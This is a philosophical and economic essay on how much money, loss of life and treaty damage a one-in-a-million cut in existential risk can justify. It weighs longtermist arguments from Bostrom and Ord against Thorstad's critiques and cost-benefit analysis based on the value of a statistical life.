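# How much collateral cost to accept for a small reduction in existential risk

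## The decision and the quantities in it

Some measures would slightly lower the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, but would also do damage. They might cost a great deal of money, restrict people's liberty, kill some of them, or break an international agreement. Moral philosophers and people who work on public policy disagree widely about how much of this damage a small reduction in risk can justify. Some philosophers hold that almost any damage is justified, because the loss would include every future generation. Government economists ask what people now alive would pay for their own safety, which gives a large but limited sum. Others would disregard very small chances, or would refuse to kill anyone for so small a chance.

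Much of this disagreement is about values or facts, but some of it is confusion, because people use "risk", "cost" and "acceptable" for several different quantities.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a disaster does not count if humanity ever recovers from it, even if the recovery takes many millennia. A nuclear war that killed billions of people might therefore not qualify.

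In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the bad thing is dying out early. Evolution into another species, equally intelligent and sentient, need not be a disaster. And some outcomes in which people survive look about as bad as extinction: a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a climate that permanently supports far fewer people. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of people who care about the long-term future, adds a case in which a misaligned AI takes over and keeps humans alive much as humans have conserved giant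 pandas.

The word "permanent" is hard to apply, because someone speaking shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether the regime would last. Greaves suggests that the takeover could be counted as an existential catastrophe either only if the great loss of value really follows, or as soon as it sharply lowers the expected value of the future. She leans towards the second. Lost liberty is also one of the costs of preventing catastrophes, and a sufficiently harsh preventive measure that nobody could ever undo would itself be an existential catastrophe.

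### Risk reduction and expected value

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, from one source or from all of them, over a stated period. The probability means little without the period, because a 1% chance over ten years is a much greater danger than a 1% chance over a century.

A reduction in risk can be measured in absolute or relative terms. Shulman and Thornley give an example with ordinary pandemics. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a chance of 1% a year. Lowering that to 0.8% is a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The good that a measure does depends on the absolute reduction. Halving a risk of two in a million is therefore as likely to prevent a catastrophe as lowering a risk of one in fifty by one in a million, even though the relative reduction is much larger in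 the first case.

The usual way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 500 people has the same expected value, counted in lives, as saving five people for certain. People disagree about whether a decision-maker should always treat the two options as equally good, especially when the probabilities are tiny.

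### The example measure and its three kinds of cost

Suppose a government could cut the chance of human extinction over the next ten years by one in a million. The measure would cost $50 billion, cause 1,000 deaths and break a treaty. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million reduction would save 8,200 existing lives in expectation.

A figure given "in expectation" doesn't show how benefits and costs are spread across possible outcomes. Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours and differ only in the things we are unsure about. If a million such worlds adopt the example measure, it prevents extinction in one of them and saves 8.2 billion people. In the other 999,999, either extinction was not coming or it happens anyway. But every one of the million worlds spends $50 billion, breaks the treaty and loses 1,000 people, for a total of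 a billion deaths.

The $50 billion stands for governance costs in money, lost liberty and delay. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it were willing to impose extreme costs for tiny reductions in existential risk. It could pay researchers in risky fields large salaries to do something else, and build remote colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. To fund this, it would raise consumption taxes and cut spending on Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation would add a loss outside the budget, since people might miss out on cures for their diseases.

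The 1,000 deaths represent direct harm to people whom the measure itself kills or injures, such as bystanders to a military strike or volunteers in a hurried vaccine trial. The boundary between direct harm and governance costs is less sharp than it looks, because cuts to medical care also kill people, though usually nobody can say which ones. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save, but not to anyone who simply adds up deaths.

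The broken treaty stands for damage to international norms. States keep many agreements partly because they expect other states to keep them, and breaking a treaty for a good reason may weaken that expectation as much as breaking it for a bad one. This damage is the hardest of the collateral costs to estimate. There may turn out to be none, or it may appear years later in a different dispute.

### One in a million beside the published estimates

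Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The number drew headlines, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh later mentioned it in a speech, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). The largest parts were AI, at 1 in 10, and pandemics, at 1 in 30, while nuclear war and climate change were at 1 in 1,000 each. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described these estimates as rounded best guesses and said none had changed much, though he thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen.

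Other estimates are lower. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, so all these figures are best read as considered opinions rather than measurements.

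These estimates are easily confused with estimates for lesser disasters, which are naturally higher. The median expert in that tournament gave 20% for a "catastrophe" by 2100, against 6% for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, by 2100. That estimate assumes rapid AI progress up to 2030. Shulman and Thornley use a threshold of 5 billion deaths. They take 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics from Ord's book, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war from a separate estimate of his. Treating the three as independent, they get a chance of about 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, of avoiding all of them for a century, and so at least a 17% chance of suffering one.

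The example measure works over ten years, so the century figures need converting to ten-year ones. Shulman and Thornley assume the same risk, x, in every decade and solve 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ = 17%, which gives x ≈ 1.85%. They add that the true figure for the coming decade may be lower, because the worst danger from AI and from pandemics may be further off. Applying the same method to the estimates of extinction and of existential catastrophe gives the following.

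| Estimate | Event and period | Probability | Even share per decade | One in a million as a part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 1 in 6 | about 1.8% | 1 part in 18,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 6% | about 0.8% | 1 part in 7,900 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster, 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 1% | about 0.13% | 1 part in 1,300 |

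A reduction of one in a million is very small even compared with the superforecasters' figure. On Ord's figure, removing a decade's risk would take about 18,000 such measures if their effects simply added up. At the example's rates, they would cost about $900 trillion and cause about 18 million deaths. The change is just as small for a single person. Shulman and Thornley cite about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, so an average American's chance of dying on the road over ten years is roughly 1,200 times as large as the reduction from the example measure.

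The example measure is also expensive for the amount of risk it removes. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures, mostly against pandemics, that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That comes to at most $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, compared with $50 billion for the example. The two figures are not quite comparable, since their catastrophe kills 5 billion people and the example's kills everyone. Still, a government that could choose either would obviously start with the cheaper measures, and the hard question is whether to adopt the example measure once those have run out.

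### The break-even condition

Write Δp for the absolute risk reduction, L for the loss that the catastrophe would bring, and C for all the collateral costs together, with L and C in the same unit. A measure is then worth taking when

Δp × L > C.

For the example measure, Δp is one in a million, so it is worth taking only if L is more than a million times C. Extinction would have to be worse than losing $50 quadrillion to outweigh the money alone, and worse than a billion deaths to outweigh the deaths alone.

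People in this debate agree on the multiplication but disagree about its inputs, especially L. If only people now alive count, L is 8.2 billion lives. Including the happy lives that future people would have led makes L enormously larger, so the same Δp justifies a far larger C. Greaves notes that on some views early extinction would not be very bad, or would not be bad at all, either because preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness or because of what humans do to other species. On those views, a cut in extinction risk may be worth nothing.

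C is nearly as contentious. Adding deaths to dollars requires an exchange rate, and governments use the value of a statistical life. This is the total that people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death that together save one life in expectation. There is no such rate for a broken treaty, but leaving the treaty out of the sum amounts to valuing it at zero. Some moral philosophers deny that the 1,000 deaths belong in a sum at all, because they think no benefit to others, however large, can outweigh a person's claim against being killed.

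Some costs, moreover, grow with L, and treating C as a fixed amount gets these wrong. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a case that it calls Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would bring the risk of extinction from this source down from 1% to 0% this century, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, and so make the future worth 5% less at all times. The paper splits the effect of an action into two terms:

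change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline of doing nothing useful. In this example, a world government raises P from 0.99 to 1 but lowers K from 100 to 95. The first term, the gain from lower risk, is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1. The second, the change in the value of the surviving future, is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4, even though it removes the risk completely.

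The value of the future makes no difference in this case, because raising it from 100 to 100 trillion increases both terms in the same proportion. The same holds for the example measure. However valuable the future is, breaking the treaty would cancel the whole gain if it made the surviving future permanently worse by more than about one part in a million, or if it raised the risk of extinction by one in a million through some other route, such as a war that the treaty would have prevented. So for people who put L very high, the $50 billion hardly matters compared with whether the damage to the treaty lasts or spreads.

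### Three meanings of "acceptable risk threshold"

When someone says that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, they may mean that it is not worth paying to remove, that an activity carrying it may go ahead, or that it is too improbable to think about. People regularly confuse these claims.

A price threshold is the largest cost, of any kind, that one should accept for a given risk reduction. It follows from the break-even condition, so the price threshold for a one-in-a-million reduction is L divided by a million. A risk ceiling is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an activity may go ahead. A probability floor is a probability below which one ignores an outcome when making the decision.

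An official licenses experiments on dangerous pathogens. Her only rule is a risk ceiling, under which she refuses any experiment with more than a one-in-a-million chance of starting an existential catastrophe. She approves a laboratory's experiment that carries a chance of one in two million. The laboratory then offers to halve that risk by installing a new ventilation system for $10 million. She can't decide from her ceiling whether to insist on the system, because the experiment already meets the ceiling and she has never settled what a further reduction is worth. She can apply the ceiling without ignoring very small chances, and may well keep a record of every one-in-a-billion hazard in the building.

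Her successor has only a price threshold. He assigns a monetary value to each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, adds it to the cost of the experiment, and approves the experiment if its benefits exceed the total. He buys the ventilation system if it is cheap enough. But he would also license an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity if its benefits were large enough, which his predecessor would have stopped immediately.

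In the example, the government primarily needs a price threshold, because it has to decide whether to buy a risk reduction at the price on offer. A ceiling on total risk would rarely decide this. On Ord's figure, the measure lowers the decade's risk from about 1.8000% to about 1.7999%, and almost any ceiling will be either above both numbers or below both. The result of applying a probability floor depends heavily on which probability is compared with it. The chance of extinction this decade, about 0.13% even on the superforecasters' figure, is well above any floor usually proposed, while the chance that this particular measure makes the difference is only one in a million.

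## The long-run view that almost any cost is worth paying

The cost threshold for the example measure is one millionth of L, the loss that extinction would bring. Some philosophers think the future lives that extinction would prevent make L so large that no cost a government could realistically impose would come near the threshold.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from a different problem, the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. A higher estimate assumes that future minds run on computers. One star's energy could power about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each century of delay would lose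 about 10³⁸ potential lives across the supercluster.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. For a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, he calls it "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last years or decades. If the resources are usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, and an extra percentage point of existential risk wastes just as much in expectation. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same reasoning, the example measure would be worth a delay of a thousand years.

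Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes the argument with a much smaller future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the calculation before disputing it. Leave out space travel and digital minds, and suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and

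10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

So even this minute reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

The example measure reduces risk by 10⁻⁶, a hundred times as much, so it saves 10¹⁰ lives in expectation. At $50 billion, it costs $5 per life. Thorstad cites an estimate by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. A government willing to pay that much per life would spend up to $50 trillion on the example measure, about half of the world's annual output. The threshold in deaths is ten billion, more than the number of people alive. The measure would therefore pass even if it killed half of humanity, as long as the survivors recovered fully and the long-run future was unharmed.

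Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more general claim, strong longtermism, in a 2021 paper. Thorstad quotes their definition in *High risk, low reward*. It holds that in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. This claim is about which options are best, so it doesn't by itself imply a duty to choose them. Greaves and MacAskill support it with cases where the cost looks very low. Thorstad reports that they put the expected cost of the early searches for dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, at fourteen cents per life saved.

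### Maxipok and its limits

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom condenses the argument into a rule he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He denies that the rule holds absolutely, since preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only moral end, and offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity as a whole. A philanthropist choosing between causes is in roughly that position, but a finance minister has particular duties to her own citizens, so maxipok doesn't require her to adopt the example measure.

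The long-run view might not imply that the philanthropist should adopt the measure either. She would first fund the cheaper measures against pandemics that Shulman and Thornley propose, and she would have to consider whether breaking the treaty raised the risk of extinction in another way.

The rule leaves out any harm that doesn't affect the probability of catastrophe, including the 1,000 deaths. It also treats all futures without a catastrophe alike. MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* because some of those futures could be permanently much worse than others.

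### What the calculation assumes

Bostrom's multiplication depends on four premises, and someone who rejects any one of them may reach a much lower price threshold.

This view assumes that an additional good life makes the world better, even if the person would otherwise never have existed, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today. Many people reject the first assumption. They think there are strong reasons to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but no comparable reason to create more people. Bostrom also assumes that future lives would be worth living. He argues that most people think present lives are worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. He adds that the conclusion still holds if future goods are discounted to some extent.

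The long-run view also requires value to keep growing as lives are added. If value instead levels off, so that no future could be worth more than a hundred times the lives of the 8.2 billion people now alive, the example measure would be worth at most 820,000 lives rather than ten billion, and its cost would rise from $5 a life to about $61,000. Bostrom replies that only some significant part of value needs to keep growing. For example, diversity might matter less and less as the population grew, while well-being continued to count in full.

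The calculation also assumes risk neutrality, which makes a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives exactly as good as saving 10¹⁰ for certain. If value has no upper limit, risk neutrality leads to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any sure good.

Lastly, the argument assumes that surviving now would secure a long future. If humanity avoids extinction this decade but dies out in the next century, the measure that prevented extinction will have saved very few of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad concentrates on this premise and accepts the other three for the sake of argument, so his objection should matter even to people who share Bostrom's values.

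### If the danger never ends

*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value, v. Each century carries the same chance of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

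The whole future is worth only four centuries if existential risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. Humanity is now certain to get this century, worth v, and will begin the next with the prospects it has today, worth V. Together these come to v/r. Before the intervention, humanity had only a 1 − r chance of obtaining them, so the gain is

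r × v/r = v.

In this model, removing this century's risk gains one century of value, v, whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 20% a century, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v. If it is 1%, the value rises from 99v to 100v. The gain is the same because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also makes the future worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The example measure makes an absolute reduction, Δp, so its gain is Δp × v/r. If the population stays at its present size and people live for a hundred years, v is 8.2 billion lives, and the measure saves 8,200 lives this century in expectation. Multiplying that by 1/r, with r at 20% a century, gives 41,000 lives at $1.2 million each. Bed nets at $5,000 a life would save ten million people for the same money. On these figures, the measure is over two hundred times as expensive per life as bed nets, whereas Bostrom's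 figures make it a thousand times cheaper.

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to reduce existential risk below about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad, who makes this point, gives 1.6 in a million. Ord's estimate of the risk in the coming century is more than 90,000 times as high.

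Giving every century the same value v may seem unfair to Bostrom, who expects humanity to spread through space. *High risk, low reward* therefore also considers centuries that grow in value. If the value of a century increases with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v rather than 0.1v. If it increases with the cube, as it might for a civilisation expanding steadily in every direction, the same cut is worth 60.5v. These values are still modest, and growth makes them astronomical only when the risk is already low. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.2% a century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about 75 million v. Making the reduction last doesn't help much either. With v constant, halving a 20% risk in every future century would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

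Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a published estimate. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. Using their most favourable inputs, they estimated that it would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. They assumed that humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with ten billion people, but people saved from a pandemic may still die in another catastrophe. When Thorstad included other dangers, for a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to $50. It rose to $250 when he also assumed that the programme worked only in this century. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

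### Whether the danger will pass

People who accept Ord's estimate generally think the present is unusually dangerous, and few expect humanity to face a one-in-six risk every century forever. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or dies out.

*High risk, low reward* models this as N centuries at the high risk r, followed by a permanently lower risk s. Let V_safe be the value of the future once the risk has fallen, which is v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

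fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V_safe.

The first term is what humanity gains during the dangerous period, and it can never exceed v. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety, which can be enormous, but only if s is very low and N is small. If r is 20% and N is two, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v when s is 0.01%, but only 1.6v when s is 1%. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth about 0.1v for either value of s, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety.

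Thorstad compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long, happy life ahead if she survives, so she should obviously put a great deal of effort into surviving. The other faces the same daily risk for a year. He will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he should mostly try to enjoy the time he has.

For the example measure, with 8.2 billion lives a century except in the last row, the different assumptions give these results.

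| Extinction risk per century | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 41,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1% forever | 820,000 | $61,000 |
| 0.1% forever | 8.2 million | $6,100 |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.01% | 1.2 million | $41,000 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 6.6 million | $7,600 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 66 million | $760 |
| Bostrom's secure billion years | 10 billion | $5 |

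In every row the measure saves far more than 1,000 lives, so for someone who only adds up deaths, the assumptions about later risk mainly affect whether it is worth $50 billion. Even if risk fell from 20% to 0.1% within two centuries, which would be a remarkable achievement, the measure would cost slightly more per life saved than bed nets.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its technology, which would produce the large drop in risk that the argument needs. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large change, and he tests one version of it, in which humanity learns to act as a single agent. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unifying the world would multiply the number of people whom either government cares about by less than seven. The argument needs risk to fall by a much larger factor. Others expect settlements in space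 to reduce the risk. Settlements would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 for the century, and an engineered pandemic could travel to Mars with the settlers.

Thorstad has more respect for Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk in estimates like Ord's comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, which they have not done so far.

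Thorstad's paper sets AI aside in a footnote, which is its main omission. In a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023), a short account of the paper, a reader called Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. A powerful AI that shared human goals might manage the other risks permanently. Another reader, Wei Dai, argued more generally that once a civilisation has developed nearly every possible technology, it can build defences against all the known dangers and will no longer be surprised by new ones. A lasting risk of 10% a century would then require a threat with no affordable defence, and Dai guessed there was about a 20% chance that one exists. A third reader called the idea of near-zero risk for the rest of time wishful thinking. Dai's defences include surveillance, which Bostrom has examined in a separate paper and which could itself be a very large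 collateral cost.

None of these arguments is strong enough to justify confidence that the risk will soon fall to 0.01% a century. But the astronomical-value argument doesn't require confidence, because expected value is an average over all the possibilities. Suppose someone thinks it 99.9% likely that the risk will stay at 20% forever and 0.1% likely that humanity will have Bostrom's secure billion years. The second possibility adds ten million lives to the 41,000 from the first, which brings the cost down to about $5,000 a life, the same as bed nets. To rank the measure clearly below bed nets, one has to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity has no such future.

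*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that this would be overconfident. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks nobody should give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving a full billion years. It makes a similar point about two economists' estimates of a constant annual extinction risk. Nicholas Stern's estimate is 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng's is at least ten times lower. Humanity would last about 1,000 years on average at 0.1%, and about 10,000 at 0.01%. If the two estimates are equally credible, humanity's expected survival time is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. That is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, because the optimistic estimate contributes most of the expected years.

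Averaging is a better reply to Thorstad than any particular prediction about how the danger will end, but it makes the argument more dependent on risk-neutral weighing. The ten million lives come from multiplying a 0.1% chance that a long future is available by a one-in-a-million chance that the measure saves it, which gives a chance of one in a billion. With Bostrom's figures for the supercluster, an even smaller chance would be enough. Thorstad's model also rules out the common argument that a high risk today makes reducing it more valuable, unless there is a real prospect that the risk will fall.

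### Ord's answer on sacrifice

Shulman and Thornley object that a government following the astronomical-value argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk. Ord disagrees, arguing that most people believe everyone matters equally regardless of race or place of birth, yet don't conclude that the best policy would demand vast sacrifices from some people for the sake of others. He thinks the belief that people matter equally whenever they live gives no more reason to draw that conclusion. A moral theory can limit what people have to give up, and especially what they may force others to give up. Uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, or a political commitment to pluralism and to avoiding coercion, could also restrain policy. Policymakers also have to consider what is feasible.

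Ord also thinks there are reasons to prevent extinction that don't involve counting future lives. Someone moved by Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations may think it especially bad to belong to the generation that ends a line of ten thousand generations.

Ord's own proposals are moderate. In *The Precipice* he estimated that the world spends less than 0.001% of its output on existential risks. He suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, with perhaps 1% as a longer-term target. One percent is now about $1 trillion a year, enough to fund some twenty measures at the example's price. Bostrom's arithmetic, at $5,000 a life, would justify spending $50 trillion on a single measure.

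So Ord's budget can't come from that arithmetic alone. Longtermism doesn't forbid him from adding moral limits, but those limits then largely determine how much to spend. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government can't use reasons of this kind to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each $1 billion. Such reasons also don't settle whether the example measure may go ahead. A limit on what people may force on others is probably a stronger objection to the 1,000 deaths than to the $50 billion, and Ord doesn't say how small a reduction in risk would be too small to justify those deaths.

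## Counting only people now alive

A government can ignore future generations and still have good reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist count, so L, the loss from extinction, is 8.2 billion lives rather than Bostrom's 10¹⁶. That is still a very large loss. But the same view can also justify running a large risk of extinction. If a dangerous new technology would save people now alive, delaying it lets some of them die, and their deaths count as much as those the delay might prevent.

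### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to slightly lower their chance of dying this year, often by about 1 in 10,000. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 for that reduction, the value is $11.8 million. The US Department of Transportation used this as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

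Economists can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, which is the more common method in Europe, or infer it from how people behave. US agencies rely mainly on wages. People who service nuclear reactors or fly new planes earn extra for the danger, and the size of the premium shows how much they mind it. Neither method reveals what someone would pay to escape certain death, or how much money would persuade them to accept it.

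### A $400 billion package for Americans

Shulman and Thornley use these prices to assess their $400 billion package, which they expect to lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, and

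0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500

American lives saved in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.

Government economists give less weight to benefits that come later, partly because money spent now could have earned a return in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley use the highest of the standard rates, 7% a year. They also assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, which gives

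$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The package passes even on a strict person-affecting view. Some of the people it would save in 2035 are not yet born, but about 80% of the American years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, and that share is worth $517 billion.

Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate as well, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

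The weak point is the estimate of the risk reduction, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On the conservative prices, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, it wouldn't be worth its cost even on the generous prices. For the pandemic measures, though, Shulman and Thornley give an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, and they expect the pandemic measures to cost less than that.

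### What voters would pay for

A government that accepted the astronomical-value argument would go much further than this package. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could adopt and keep such a policy, because most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay, so the policies it supports rarely require them to pay much more than is in their own interest. Presidents since Reagan have also required US agencies to use it for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that gave its results too little weight.

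This argument concerns what a democratic government may do and can keep doing. It doesn't show that greater sacrifices would be a mistake. But Shulman and Thornley also claim that taking only the measures that pass a cost-benefit test would leave little extra risk, since the best measures against AI disasters and pandemics pass it and later measures tend to overlap with earlier ones.

They illustrate the overlap with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but once a government has adopted one, the other removes only 0.25.

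Refuges are the main exception. A bunker from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation would save almost nobody now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet it might do a lot to prevent an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges up to the amount citizens would pay for the sake of others, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. One precedent is a US Department of Justice rule on access for disabled people, which the department justified partly by what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to have it. If Americans would each give $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

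That amount could grow. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. So the price threshold on this approach depends partly on persuasion. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to make their case to the public, but not to press governments to spend more than the public will support.

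### Spending as a share of national income

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans cut back on economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think that the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from this comparison in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, although he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

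That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do so. In Jones's model, a person divides her income between consumption, c, and safety, x. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as she spends more. If she survives, she gets a future life worth V. The best amount to spend is the one at which

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

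The left side is what she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what she gains by spending that dollar on safety, which is the fall in risk times the value of her future life, discounted for time by β.

In Jones's baseline, the risk of extinction is 1%, and half of that risk would remain however much was spent. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, even for people who place no value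 on future generations.

These percentages look too high given Jones's own value for a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 to each person. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones measures income in units of ten years' income but the value of a life in years of consumption, which makes lives count for ten times too much against the spending. With the units matched, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing.

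Jones's figure of 1% of GDP may still be right if spending reduces risk more than his baseline assumes. Spending that much every year for a decade costs each American $8,500, which, at $10 million a life, is worth paying to lower the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. So the spending is worthwhile if it removes about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than that. They expect $400 billion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while in Jones's baseline the same money would lower it by about 0.005.

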